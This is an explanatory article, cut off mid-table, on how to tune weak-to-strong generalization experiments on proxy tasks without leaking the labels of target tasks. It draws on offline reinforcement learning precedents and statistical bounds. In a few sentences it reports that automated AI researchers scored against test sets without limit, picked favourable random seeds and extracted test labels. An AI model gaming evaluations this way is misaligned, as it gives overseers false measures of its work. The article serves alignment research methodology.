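# Tuning weak-to-strong experiments on labelled tasks and testing on tasks whose labels are withheld

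## Why weak-to-strong experiments need a rule for choosing settings

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable model, trained on the error-prone labels of a less capable one, becomes more accurate than those labels. Researchers study it as a stand-in for a harder problem, which is that people may have to train AI systems on tasks that people cannot reliably check, such as judging whether a million lines of intricate code are safe to run. Nobody would have the answers needed to score an experiment on the real problem, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small language model in place of the human and a large one in place of the superhuman system.

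In a weak-to-strong experiment, the experimenter has the correct answers, which a real overseer would lack. The experimenter needs them for scoring, but can also use them, openly or not, to pick the learning rate, loss weight or stopping point that makes a method look good. How much we can learn about real oversight from the result then depends on how the experimenter chose those settings.

### Three models and one score

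The experiment uses three models and a task with known answers, such as a set of yes-or-no questions. Burns and colleagues split the training data of each language task in half. On one half, they fine-tuned a small pretrained model (that is, trained it further) with the correct answers. This model, the weak supervisor, then labelled the other half, making some mistakes. They trained a much larger pretrained model, the strong student, on those labels alone. They also trained a separate copy of the larger model on correct answers. Its score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the larger model can do under perfect supervision. They then gave all three models the same test and marked the results against the correct answers.

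The training objective rewards the student for matching its supervisor's labels, so it isn't obvious that the student should beat the supervisor. Burns and colleagues argued that a large pretrained model already has good internal representations of many tasks, so the weak labels only need to indicate which task to perform. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap between supervisor and ceiling. On reward modelling, where the task is to predict which of two chatbot answers a person prefers, students usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

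The measure behind these fractions is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student score − weak score) / (ceiling score − weak score)

If the weak supervisor scores 70%, the student 80% and the ceiling 90%, the PGR is (80 − 70) / (90 − 70) = 0.5. A student that matches its supervisor gets 0, one that matches the ceiling gets 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor gets a negative number. When the gap between supervisor and ceiling is narrow, small changes in the student's accuracy have a large effect on the PGR. With a supervisor at 70% and a ceiling at 72%, one point of student accuracy changes it by 0.5. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that repeated the experiment with openly available models, left four of its 25 datasets out of the results because all three models scored almost perfectly on them.

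Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) still uses PGR, as the score that AI agents try to raise when they search for new training methods. But calculating PGR requires correct answers, because all three of its terms depend on them.

### How machine learning normally chooses settings

A model learns its internal weights from data, but the experimenter has to choose how the training runs. In *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024) describe hyperparameters as configuration variables that control a learning algorithm but that the algorithm does not adjust itself. A setting is a hyperparameter, and a configuration is one choice of all the settings. For example, EleutherAI's student trained with a learning rate of 0.00008, an effective batch of 32 examples per update, a limit of three epochs (passes through the data) and a weight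 of 0.5 on an extra loss term.

The choice of settings can matter as much as the choice of method. Franceschi and colleagues describe a 2015 study of sentiment analysis in which Yogatama and colleagues tuned seven settings of logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. It reached 91.56% accuracy on Amazon electronics reviews. Two convolutional neural networks, then the state of the art, reached 91.58% and 92.22%. A researcher who compares a carefully tuned method with a carelessly tuned one may be measuring the difference in tuning rather than the difference between the methods.

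Experimenters ordinarily choose settings by splitting the labelled data into three parts. They train a model on the first part under each candidate configuration, then score every model on the second part, the validation set. The lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025) describes the usual search as a black-box problem, in which the search procedure receives only the validation loss of each configuration. The experimenters keep the best configuration and report its score on the third part, a test set held back until the end. They need the test set because, when many configurations are compared, the best one's validation score is partly due to luck.

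All of this assumes that the validation labels are correct. The overseer of a superhuman system has no such labels for the task at hand, and would not need a weak supervisor if they had enough of them. The same problem arises in research on noisy labels. *Intersection of Parallels as an Early Stopping Criterion* (2022) notes that when the training labels are noisy, it is unrealistic to expect an accurately labelled validation set for deciding when to stop training.

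The overseer could validate on the weak labels instead, as EleutherAI did to decide when to stop training its students. But agreement with the supervisor is the wrong thing to maximise. Suppose the weak labels are 70% correct on a yes-or-no task. A student that copies the supervisor perfectly agrees with 100% of the validation labels, but it is right only 70% of the time and has a PGR of 0. Ranking by weak labels would place it above a student that answers every question correctly, because the correct student agrees with only 70% of the labels.

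In 2023, Burns and colleagues measured how much using the correct answers to choose one setting, the stopping point, improves results. On language tasks, stopping at the best moment by the correct answers gave a PGR about 15 points higher than training to the end and 10 points higher than stopping by weak labels, though they added that such a criterion "does not constitute a valid method". Stopping by weak labels therefore gained roughly 5 points over no early stopping. The figures for the best moment are probably a little too high because, as the paper acknowledges, the peak of a noisy curve is partly luck. But they cover only one setting, and an experimenter who tuned several against the correct answers could gain more.

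### Settings that govern optimisation and settings that limit imitation

Optimisation settings control how quickly and stably training fits whatever labels it receives. They include the learning rate (the size of each update), the batch size and the schedule for raising and lowering the learning rate. *What Is Hyperparameter Optimization?*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, groups the learning rate and batch size as settings that affect convergence, and treats separately the settings that guard against overfitting, such as weight decay and dropout. In weak-to-strong training, the most important kind of overfitting is to the supervisor's mistakes. Imitation-limiting settings control how closely the student copies the supervisor's labels, including the errors. Examples are the number of training steps, the share of labels the experimenter filters out, and the weight on a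 loss term that rewards the student for trusting its own predictions.

The distinction matters when tuning without correct answers. If the learning rate is far too high, the training loss blows up, and researchers can see this using only the weak labels. An imitation-limiting setting is supposed to make the student fit those labels less well, so a poorer fit can mean either that the student has ignored the supervisor's errors or that it has failed to learn the task. Researchers need correct answers to tell which. The two groups overlap somewhat, because a low learning rate combined with few steps also keeps the student close to its pretrained state and so limits imitation.

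The simplest limit is on the number of training steps. Unlike in ordinary overfitting, a student can overfit to its supervisor without seeing any example twice, because the supervisor's errors follow patterns. On reward modelling, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, Burns and colleagues often saw accuracy rise and then fall well before the end of the first epoch. When the two models were close in size, accuracy typically kept rising, so a rule that stops training early enough for the first kind of pair would stop it too soon for the second.

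Theoretical work also supports limiting training. In a simplified mathematical model with plentiful data, *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that an early-stopped student can outperform its supervisor. In the accompanying experiments, further training often brought accuracy back down to the supervisor's level or below it. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error and concludes that the student should avoid excessive training. The amount of data can matter too. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds that an intermediate number of weakly labelled examples works best, and cites large-scale experiments in which adding more eventually eliminated the gain. These effects are not specific to language models. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes early stopping as crucial when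 labels are noisy and of little benefit when they are clean and the classes are truly separable.

Filtering discards the labels that look least trustworthy. Burns and colleagues tried training only on the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were very bad, at around 60% accuracy, but stopped helping once they reached 70% to 80%. The right share to discard therefore depends on the supervisor's accuracy, which an overseer can't measure directly without correct answers. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) warns that simply removing wrong labels can lower the quality of the remaining questions and leave the student weak on hard ones. EleutherAI generally dropped the 10% of examples on which a simple classifier using the student's internal activations disagreed most with the weak labels,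 but this gave worse results than training on everything. *Trust Functions* (2026) instead trains a predictor of label correctness on the supervisor's internal states and keeps a high-trust subset, but even a better filter of this kind needs a cut-off.

### An example: the weight of the confidence loss

The auxiliary confidence loss of Burns and colleagues shows how much can hang on one number. Take a yes-or-no task. For an example x, let f(x) be the student's probability of "yes" and w(x) the supervisor's. Let h(x) be the student's own prediction after hardening, which means rounding it to 1 if it lies above a threshold and to 0 otherwise. The loss is

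L = (1 − a) × CE(f(x), w(x)) + a × CE(f(x), h(x))

where CE is cross-entropy, a penalty for the mismatch between the student's probability and a target, and a is a weight between 0 and 1. The first term pulls the student towards the weak label and the second towards its own current verdict.

The loss is equivalent to training on a single blended target, (1 − a) × w(x) + a × h(x). Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of w(x) = 0.3, while the student gives it 0.8, which hardens to h(x) = 1. With a = 0 the target is 0.3, which trains the student towards the supervisor's "no". With a = 0.25 the target is 0.475, which still slightly favours "no". At a = 0.5 it is 0.65, and at a = 0.75 it is 0.825, so the student keeps its "yes". When a is 0.5 or higher, the blended target never favours the supervisor's answer in a disagreement, however confident the supervisor is. At a = 1 the weak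 labels drop out of the loss, and training only makes the student more certain of what it already predicts.

Raising a therefore makes the student copy fewer of the supervisor's errors and keep more of its own. Whether this helps depends on which model is right more often when they disagree, which cannot be determined from the weak labels.

The method also requires other choices. Burns and colleagues raised a gradually from 0 to its maximum over the first 20% of training, so that the student learned from the weak labels before its own predictions carried much weight. They also set the hardening threshold so that exactly half of each batch was classed as "yes", which builds in an assumption about how often "yes" is correct. With their smallest supervisor and largest student, the loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, though it did slightly worse than plain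 training for smaller students. The loss also made the choice of stopping point matter less when the gap between the models was large. Stopping by correct answers rather than by weak labels then raised PGR by 15 points under plain training, but by only about 5 with the confidence loss. Because the loss and the stopping point have partly the same effect, an experimenter has to choose them together.

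### Tuning on other tasks

An overseer who has no answers for one task usually has them for others, so the proposal is to choose the settings on those other tasks. A proxy task is one whose correct labels the experimenter may use for tuning, and a target task is one whose correct labels the experimenter may not use until every choice is final. The experimenter runs the weak-to-strong experiment on the proxy tasks under many configurations, using the correct answers freely to find the best one, and fixes that configuration, or the rule that picks it, before seeing any target score. The student then trains on the target tasks with weak labels only, and the experimenter uses the correct answers once, to score the result. For the confidence loss, this could mean trying a = 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 on a dozen datasets with known answers, keeping the best value, and reporting whatever it scores on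 new datasets.

Others have asked for something similar. EleutherAI found that results varied so much between tasks and model sizes that overseeing superhuman models would require its own "validation set", with a signal more reliable than naive human supervision. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues let AI agents score their ideas against the test set without limit. They acknowledged that the test set had in essence become a validation set, and urged tests on entirely held-out datasets. Proxy tasks can supply a validation signal, but it is indirect because their labels answer different questions from those in the target task. For example, a weight of 0.5 could do best on every proxy task and still be a poor choice for a target task that needs a weight of 0.

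## The procedure step by step, and where labels can leak in

Tuning on proxy tasks tells us something about real oversight only if the correct labels of the target tasks have no influence on any choice. The experimenter therefore has to make the choices in a fixed order:

1. Divide the available tasks into proxy tasks and target tasks.
2. List the candidate configurations. Settle everything else that affects the result too, including the models, the prompts, the number of repeated runs and the way of averaging scores.
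3. On every proxy task, train a strong student on weak labels under each candidate configuration, and score it against the correct answers.
4. Combine each candidate's proxy scores into a single number.
5. Freeze the candidate with the best number.
6. On every target task, train a student on weak labels with the frozen configuration, and save its predictions.
7. Open the correct target labels, score the saved predictions once, and report the result beside the scores of an untuned default and of oracle tuning.

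In symbols, let s(c, t) be the score of candidate configuration c on task t, averaged over repeated runs. With n proxy tasks, the experimenter freezes the configuration c* that maximises

[s(c, t₁) + s(c, t₂) + … + s(c, tₙ)] / n

and the transfer loss on a target task T is

(highest s(c, T) among the candidates) − s(c*, T).

Step 1 has to assign whole tasks to either the proxy set or the target set. An experimenter who split one dataset's questions between the two sets would be doing ordinary validation, with correct labels for the task that the overseer cannot check. Related datasets also belong in the same set. Two collections of product reviews labelled for sentiment are nearly the same task, so tuning on one and testing on the other shows little about how settings carry over to an unfamiliar task.

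The simulation needs one exception to the ban on target labels, because the weak supervisor learns each task from correct answers. To keep this from affecting the student, a separate person or script can train the supervisor, using settings fixed in advance, and pass on only the weak labels. The strong ceiling also needs correct target labels, so it is not trained until step 7.

Step 7 compares the frozen score with the default score, to measure how much tuning helped, and with the oracle-tuned score, to measure the transfer loss. The experimenter has to choose the default settings without using the target tasks, for example by taking them from the method's published code. To find the oracle-tuned score, the experimenter trains target students under all the other candidates, but only after saving the frozen student's predictions. The oracle-tuned score is a little too high because the best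 of several noisy scores is partly luck, and this makes the transfer loss a little too high as well. Choosing the best candidate on one set of random seeds and scoring it on another reduces the error.

### A worked example

Suppose an experimenter wants to choose the weight a of the confidence loss, which sets how much the student trains on its own predictions rather than the weak labels. The candidates are 0, 0.5 and 0.75. The experimenter has four proxy tasks, A to D, and one target task, E. The PGRs below are invented.

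| Task | a = 0 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy A | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Proxy B | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Proxy C | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Proxy D | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Proxy mean | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.425 |
| Target E | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The setting a = 0.5 has the highest proxy mean, 0.45, so the experimenter freezes it. It scores 0.40 on task E, where a = 0.75 would have scored 0.70, so the transfer loss is 0.30. If the untuned default is plain training (a = 0), tuning on the proxies raised the target score by 0.05 out of a possible 0.35.

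The experimenter followed every step correctly and still missed most of the gain. Proxy tasks A and C do best at 0.5, while B and D do best at 0.75. The mean hides this difference, and E happens to behave like B and D.

The proxy mean of 0.45 is also too optimistic as a forecast for a new task, because the experimenter picked a = 0.5 for having the highest mean on those same four tasks. Leave-one-task-out estimation gives a fairer forecast without using any target task. The experimenter holds out one proxy task, chooses the value of a using the other three, scores that value on the held-out task, and repeats this for each proxy task.

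| Task left out | Mean of the others at 0.5 | Mean of the others at 0.75 | Chosen a | Score on the task left out | Best possible score | Transfer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 0.450 | 0.367 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.417 | 0.483 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.500 | 0.433 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The held-out scores average 0.375, well below 0.45, and the transfer losses average about 0.14. On the same four tasks, plain training averages 0.25 and the best candidate for each task averages about 0.51. Choosing a candidate on other tasks therefore gives a little under half of the available gain over plain training.

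The figure of 0.375 describes the whole procedure of choosing a setting using three proxy tasks, not the specific setting a = 0.5. When C is left out, the procedure picks 0.75 instead, which is the worst candidate for C. An average over four tasks is also very uncertain. The loss of 0.30 on E is twice the average but no larger than the loss on C, so it should not be very surprising. If two of the proxy tasks were closely related, the experimenter would have to leave them out together, since otherwise the results on one would reveal the best setting for the other.

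### Which average to use

When the ceiling barely exceeds the supervisor, a small error in any of the three scores can change PGR a lot. For example, if the supervisor scores 70% and the student 71%, PGR is 0.5 with a measured ceiling of 72% but 1 with a measured ceiling of 71%.

One task with a small gap can therefore decide which configuration wins. Suppose the gap is 20 points on each of tasks A to D, and the experimenter adds a fifth proxy task, F, with a supervisor at 70% and a ceiling at 72%. The students on F score 70%, 71% and 72% as a rises from 0 to 0.75, which gives PGRs of 0, 0.5 and 1. On a test of 1,000 questions, the better two students differ by just ten correct answers. Here is how four ways of combining the five tasks compare the two leading candidates:

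| Measure over tasks A to D and F | a = 0.5 | a = 0.75 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean PGR | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Median PGR | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Mean accuracy gain over the supervisor, in points | 7.4 | 7.2 | 0.5 |
| Mean rank (1 is best) | 1.6 | 1.6 | tie |

Before F was added to the set, 0.5 was the best choice by mean PGR, median PGR, accuracy and ranks. Ten answers on one task reversed the choice by mean PGR and produced a tie in the ranks.

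All four measures have drawbacks. The median resists a single extreme score, but it also ignores a configuration's complete failure on two tasks out of five. Mean accuracy doesn't divide by a small gap, but it gives most weight to the tasks with the most room for improvement. Ranks treat a lead of 0.01 the same as a lead of 0.30. The interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores, is a compromise. *Design-Bench* (2022), a set of problems in designing molecules, robots and other objects from recorded data, reports it alongside the mean and the median.

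A reasonable approach is to name one measure for choosing the configuration, name a tie-breaking rule, and report the other measures too. If the best configuration depends on the measure, the choice is fragile and readers should know. The experimenter can also exclude tasks with a gap below, say, five points, provided they fix this threshold before training any student.

### Two precedents in offline reinforcement learning

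Researchers in offline reinforcement learning have faced the same problem for years. Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot's controller, to choose actions that earn reward. In the offline version, the agent learns only from a fixed log of past behaviour, because letting it experiment would be too expensive or dangerous. Researchers usually work with a simulated robot, though, so they can test any trained agent in the simulator. The simulator is there for scoring, like the correct answers in a weak-to-strong experiment, but researchers can also use it to choose settings, which someone with only the log could not do.

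Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) objected that earlier researchers had tuned their settings in the simulator, which made their results too optimistic about truly offline use. Their benchmark, *D4RL*, is a collection of logs and simulators for offline reinforcement learning. Its evaluation protocol labels some tasks in each domain as "training" tasks, on which researchers may tune, and others as "evaluation" tasks, on which they measure final performance. An appendix specifies that researchers should not tune on the evaluation tasks.

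The tuning tasks resemble the test tasks much more closely in some domains than in others. For simulated walking robots, researchers tune on the half-cheetah and test on the hopper, or tune on a two-legged walker and test on the four-legged ant. For a robotic hand, they tune on twirling a pen and opening a door, and test on hammering a nail and moving a ball. Each training maze has an evaluation maze of the same type, so carrying a setting over between mazes is a much easier test than carrying one over from pen twirling to hammering.

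Fu and colleagues did not fully apply their own protocol. The recommended split leaves out three of the seven domains (traffic control, kitchen tasks and driving). Their results come mostly from the default settings of public code and include no scores for the evaluation mazes or the ant, so they did not test how well settings chosen on the training tasks carry over to the evaluation tasks.

Gulcehre, Wang and colleagues (2020) ran such a test in *RL Unplugged*. They distinguish online policy selection, in which researchers run all the agents in the environment and pick the best, from offline policy selection, in which researchers must pick without running them. They note that online selection gives an overly optimistic picture and favours methods with many settings over robust ones. Of their 46 Atari video games, nine allow online selection and the other 37 only offline selection. To make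 the nine representative, they ordered all the games by difficulty and took every fifth. They divided two sets of simulated control tasks in the same way, five to four and four to three.

For the offline group, Gulcehre and colleagues used what they called a naive approach, essentially steps 3 to 6 above. For each algorithm, they found the settings with the best mean score (median on Atari) on the online-selection tasks and applied them unchanged to the offline-selection tasks in the same domain. The scores of DQN, a standard algorithm for Atari games, dropped significantly on the 37 games, while those of two newer algorithms, REM and IQN, did not. They concluded that DQN is not very robust to the choice of settings.

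That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect, because the drop is measured between two different groups of games and DQN may do worse on the second group under any settings. A transfer loss avoids this problem by comparing the frozen configuration with the best candidate on the same task. This is a good reason to include the oracle-tuned score in step 7, despite the extra training.

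### Freezing a value or freezing a rule

The simplest option is to freeze a value, such as a = 0.5 or 500 training steps. An experimenter can instead freeze a selection rule, which uses measurements that need no target labels to choose a configuration for each target task. For example, the rule "stop when agreement with held-out weak labels peaks" can give a different stopping point on every task. A rule makes sense when the best setting varies between tasks and such measurements can predict how it varies.

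*Design-Bench* gives working examples of tuning without the withheld scores. Researchers using the benchmark have a table of past designs with their scores, and must propose better designs without consulting the true scoring function. The benchmark's guidelines require tuning to respect the same limit, and give a tuning method for each algorithm. For one algorithm, which uses a generative model with a weight called β, the researcher chooses the smallest β at which the model's internal representation does not collapse. The researcher can check this without scoring any new design. For another algorithm, the learning rate on every task is a base rate multiplied by √d, where d is the number of dimensions in the design. A robot body with 60 dimensions gets about 7.7 times the base rate, and a controller with 5,126 dimensions gets about 72 times.

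Offline reinforcement learning has more elaborate rules for choosing settings. Wang, Sakhadeo and colleagues (2022), in *No More Pesky Hyperparameters*, fit a model of the environment to the logged data, simulate learning inside it under many settings, and keep those that look promising. *A Strong Baseline for Batch Imitation Learning* (2023) starts from a few agents of known quality. It tries several versions of a method for estimating quality from the log alone, keeps the version that ranks the known agents most accurately, and uses it to choose settings for new agents. Like proxy tasks, the known agents show which measurement to trust when the true score is unavailable.

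Some settings are hard to tune this way. *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that the most important setting in its field, how closely a new agent must follow the logged actions, "cannot realistically be tuned" from offline estimates. Choosing it well would require knowing when those estimates stop being reliable. In weak-to-strong training, settings that limit how closely the student imitates the weak labels pose much the same difficulty, because those labels cannot show whether the student is right when it departs from them.

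Using a rule also creates a risk of overfitting to the proxy tasks. In the worked example, suppose the experimenter trains a student with a = 0 on each task, and it disagrees with the weak labels 10% of the time on A, 25% on B, 8% on C, 22% on D and 30% on E. The rule "use 0.75 if disagreement exceeds 15%, and 0.5 otherwise" then gives the best candidate on all four proxy tasks and on E.

Four tasks are too few to support this rule, even though it looks like a great improvement on a fixed value. Two of the proxies do best at 0.5 and two at 0.75. An irrelevant measurement, such as the average length of a question, would separate the two pairs perfectly by chance one time in three. An experimenter who tried three unrelated measurements of this kind would have about a 70% chance of finding at least one that separates them perfectly.

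Leaving out one task at a time does not solve this if the experimenter chose the measurement after looking at all four tasks. The remedy is meta-validation, setting aside some whole tasks before designing the rule and then testing the finished rule on them. Those tasks must be separate from the final targets, because if the rule fails, the experimenter will probably design another. In weak-to-strong research, Zaveri has studied a rule frozen this way.

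### How target labels leak into the result

Target labels can influence a result even if no student trains on them. This happens most obviously when the experimenter chooses the method after seeing target scores. Suppose the experimenter tunes the confidence loss only on proxy tasks and it scores 0.40 on the target. The experimenter then tries filtering the weak labels, tuned the same way, which scores 0.60, and publishes a paper about filtering. The experimenter froze both configurations properly, but used the target labels to choose between the methods. The choice of method belongs with the other choices in step 2 or step 5. If the experimenter has a new idea after step 7, testing it fairly requires new target tasks. Published results can cause the same problem, because a researcher who already knows which methods do well on a popular dataset cannot treat that dataset as unseen.

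Repeated submissions are a more gradual version of this leak. On task E in the worked example, an experimenter who tries one candidate at random reports an average score of 0.48. Trying two and reporting the better raises the average to 0.60, and trying all three raises it to 0.70. *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (Kurenkov and Kolesnikov, 2021) calculates the same effect for real algorithms on a simulated hopping robot. It uses published results for many configurations of each algorithm to work out the expected best score when a researcher can run only a given number of randomly chosen agents in the simulator.

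| Algorithm | 1 trial | 2 trials | 4 trials | 8 trials | All trials | Configurations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 1,794 | 2,057 | – | – | 2,179 | 3 |
| CQL | 1,773 | 1,954 | 2,161 | 2,391 | 2,832 | 30 |
| CRR | 1,013 | 1,339 | 1,545 | 1,636 | 1,668 | 12 |
| BREMEN | 883 | 1,148 | 1,439 | 1,691 | 1,795 | 12 |

Behavioural cloning, which imitates the log, scores best with up to four trials. With more trials, CQL, a more sophisticated method, overtakes it and finishes 30% ahead, partly because it has ten times as many configurations to try. CRR and BREMEN also swap places by the eighth trial. Extra trials therefore raise every method's score and can change which method appears best. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov recommend reporting performance as a function of the number of target evaluations allowed when a procedure permits more than one. Repeated evaluation can also be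 used to pick favourable random seeds and extract individual test labels, and automated researchers in weak-to-strong experiments have done both.

Labels can leak in through the prompt, which researchers don't always think of as a setting. The wording of a question, the words that stand for the two answers, and any worked examples can all change a student's accuracy. An experimenter who tries five wordings on the target task and keeps the most accurate has done oracle tuning, even if the learning rate and loss weight were frozen. Worked examples from the target task leak labels more directly, because their correct answers are target labels. It is safer to fix one template on the proxy tasks, along with a mechanical rule for fitting new questions into it.

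Assumptions about class balance, such as the half-and-half threshold in the confidence loss, can also leak label information. If only 200 of 1,000 answers are really "yes", the threshold will still mark 500 as "yes", so at least 300 of the student's hardened predictions must be wrong. Many experimenters would avoid this by balancing the dataset in advance, but that requires the correct labels, which a real overseer would not have. The overseer could estimate the share of "yes" answers from the weak labels or carry over a share from the proxy tasks, and the experiment should include any resulting error.

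Finally, an experimenter can drop tasks after seeing the scores. If the frozen configuration scores 0.40 on one target and 0.10 on another, leaving out the second as "too noisy" raises the mean from 0.25 to 0.40. Some exclusions are harmless. Gulcehre and colleagues left out Atari games on which the agent that produced the log had done little better than random play, a criterion that does not depend on how the compared algorithms perform. They also left two algorithms out of their locomotion results because they could not get them to work well, and said the fault might lie in their own code. That decision did depend on performance, so disclosing it was important. An experimenter who wants to exclude a target task for a reason discovered late can report the average with and without it.

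### Whether later researchers kept to the rules

D4RL became popular, but its division of tasks was adopted less widely. Rafailov, Hatch and colleagues (2024), in *D5RL*, call D4RL perhaps the most widely used set of benchmarks in offline reinforcement learning. Yet in 2021, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov observed that most comparisons of new algorithms still reported the best settings found by online evaluation. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that most methods relied on running agents in the environment to judge their quality, rather than estimating it from logged data.

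*A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers still frequently tune with extensive online evaluation and do not document it. Much earlier work also proposes different settings, or different ranges to search, for each task. The paper argues that this amounts to proposing a different method for each task, so it defines a method as an algorithm together with a fixed range for every setting. This is a stricter form of step 2 because it prevents researchers from adjusting the list of candidates to suit the target.

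Jackson and colleagues also show that algorithms developed on tasks that are too alike can do poorly on other tasks. They re-tested MOPO, MOReL and COMBO, three algorithms whose inventors had evaluated them only on simulated locomotion. On every dataset outside locomotion, all three ranked sixth or lower among ten algorithms and failed to beat behavioural cloning, however many trials the researchers allowed. The researchers attribute this partly to overfitted settings. This suggests that, for weak-to-strong experiments, a few varied proxy tasks may be more useful than a dozen of one kind.

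Settings chosen for each task can make a large difference, which helps explain why researchers keep using them. *Guided Flow Policy* (2025) re-ran earlier algorithms with settings specific to each environment. On one humanoid maze, changing how the ReBRAC algorithm combines its two value estimates raised its score from 22 to about 59. A comparison that tuned only the new method this way would be badly misleading, and the paper by default applied the same environment-specific settings to its own method and its rivals.

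Newer work follows the rules more closely, though only in part. The benchmark *OGBench* (2024) provides five tasks in each environment and names one as the default. It suggests tuning on the default tasks and using the other four for validation. *Flow Q-Learning* (2025) does this, tuning each method on the default task and reusing the settings on the other four. *ReBRAC-v2* (Tarasov and Katzschmann, 2026) goes further. It tried roughly 600 configurations on six tasks to develop a shared recipe, then froze everything except two weights that control how closely the agent imitates the log. It chose those weights from 16 combinations on each environment's default task and reused them on the other four. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) fixes three of its method's settings across each benchmark but tunes a fourth, and some of its settings differ from task to task on the OCBench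 benchmark.

This improves on tuning every task separately, but it is weaker than the procedure above. Tarasov and Katzschmann's main result is an average of 74.8 over 50 tasks in ten environments, against 52.3 for the next-best method. Those 50 include the ten default tasks used for tuning, so the average mixes scores from tuning tasks with scores from transfer. The other 40 are also closely related to the default tasks, because the five tasks in an OGBench environment differ only in the goal that the agent must reach. A split that kept related tasks together would make all five proxy tasks or all five targets.

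## What theory guarantees about a setting chosen on other tasks

In the worked example with tasks A to D, the average transfer loss was about 0.14. More proxy tasks would reduce that loss but not eliminate it.

### Three parts of the transfer loss

Suppose the experimenter draws proxy tasks at random from one large population of tasks and target tasks from another, which may or may not be the same. Each candidate configuration has an average score over each population. The average transfer loss is then the sum of three gaps, all measured on target tasks:

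| Part | Gap in average target score | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-choice loss | From tuning every target separately to the best single configuration for the target population | A selection rule that picks different settings for different tasks |
| Mismatch loss | From the best single configuration for the target population to the best one for the proxy population | Proxy tasks that are more like the targets |
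| Sampling loss | From the best single configuration for the proxy population to the frozen one | More proxy tasks |

With unlimited proxy tasks, the experimenter would find the best configuration for the proxy population, and the sampling loss would fall to zero. The other two losses would not change.

We can split the loss in the worked example by treating tasks A to D as the whole population. Tuning each task separately gives an average PGR of 0.5125, and the best single value, a = 0.5, gives 0.45, so the fixed-choice loss is 0.0625. Choosing the value on three tasks and testing on the fourth gives an average of 0.375, so the sampling loss is 0.075. There is no mismatch loss, because the tasks left out come from the same four. The sampling loss, which comes from having too few proxies, is a little over half of the total loss of 0.1375.

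### A guarantee for independent proxy tasks

Probability theory can bound the sampling loss if the proxies and targets come from the same population, the n proxy tasks are independent draws from it, and every score lies between 0 and 1. Accuracy meets the last condition, but PGR can fall below 0 or exceed 1.

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent, bounded quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. For a single configuration, the probability that its proxy mean is more than e away from its expected score is at most 2 × exp(−2ne²). The experimenter compares m candidates and doesn't know in advance which will win, so the guarantee has to cover all of them. Adding up their probabilities (the union bound) gives at most 2m × exp(−2ne²). Setting this equal to a small failure probability d and solving for e gives

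e = √[ln(2m/d) / (2n)]

With probability at least 1 − d, every proxy mean is then within e of the truth. In the worst case, the frozen configuration looked better than it is by e, and the best one looked worse than it is by e. The frozen configuration's expected score is therefore within

2 × √[ln(2m/d) / (2n)]

of the best fixed configuration's.

Burns and colleagues tuned on eight datasets. With eight proxy tasks, 10 candidates and a failure probability of 0.1, the bound is about 1.15. Scores range from 0 to 1, so a bound above 1 guarantees nothing. Lowering it to 0.1 would take about 1,060 proxy tasks. Even then, the bound would cover only the average over new tasks, and the loss on a particular target could be much larger.

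The same bound holds for selection rules if m counts every rule that the experimenter might have frozen. Twenty measurements with ten possible thresholds each make 200 rules, which raises the requirement from 1,060 tasks to about 1,660. The requirement grows only logarithmically with m, but halving the bound takes four times as many tasks.

### Why the bound is loose, and why independence is doubtful

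The bound from Hoeffding's inequality holds even for configurations that score 0 on half the tasks and 1 on the other half. Real scores vary less, and they tend to rise and fall together because a hard task lowers all of them. The choice depends only on the differences between configurations on the same task, so the inequality can be applied to those differences instead. If no two configurations differ by more than 0.1 on any task, this guarantees a sampling loss below 0.05 with 36 tasks, where the original bound would need about 4,240. With eight tasks, the improved bound is 0.106, which is weaker than the limit of 0.1 already implied by the assumption.

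Choosing a configuration on other tasks typically works better than in the worst case. Suppose one configuration beats another by 0.05 on average, and the difference is normally distributed across tasks with a standard deviation of 0.05. The worse configuration then has the higher mean over eight tasks only about 0.2% of the time. If the true advantage is 0.01, this happens about 29% of the time, but choosing the worse configuration then lowers average performance by only 0.01. Eight varied proxies may therefore be enough to avoid serious sampling loss, although the worst-case theory cannot guarantee it.

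The guarantee requires the tasks to be independent, but benchmark collections often contain datasets with the same sources or question format. If the differences between two configurations have a correlation of 0.3 across any two tasks, an average over eight tasks is only as precise as an average over 2.6 independent tasks. Adding more tasks never raises that equivalent above 3.3.

### When the best choice reverses

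Mismatch loss can be large even when the proxy results are clear. This is especially a risk for settings that limit imitation, because the best value depends on how reliable the weak labels are compared with the predictions the student would make without them. A simple two-source model with invented numbers illustrates the problem.

On a yes-or-no task where the weak label and the student's own belief from pretraining err independently, a setting that limits imitation, such as the weight of the confidence loss, matters only when the two disagree. It then determines which one the trained student follows.

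| | Proxy task | Target task |
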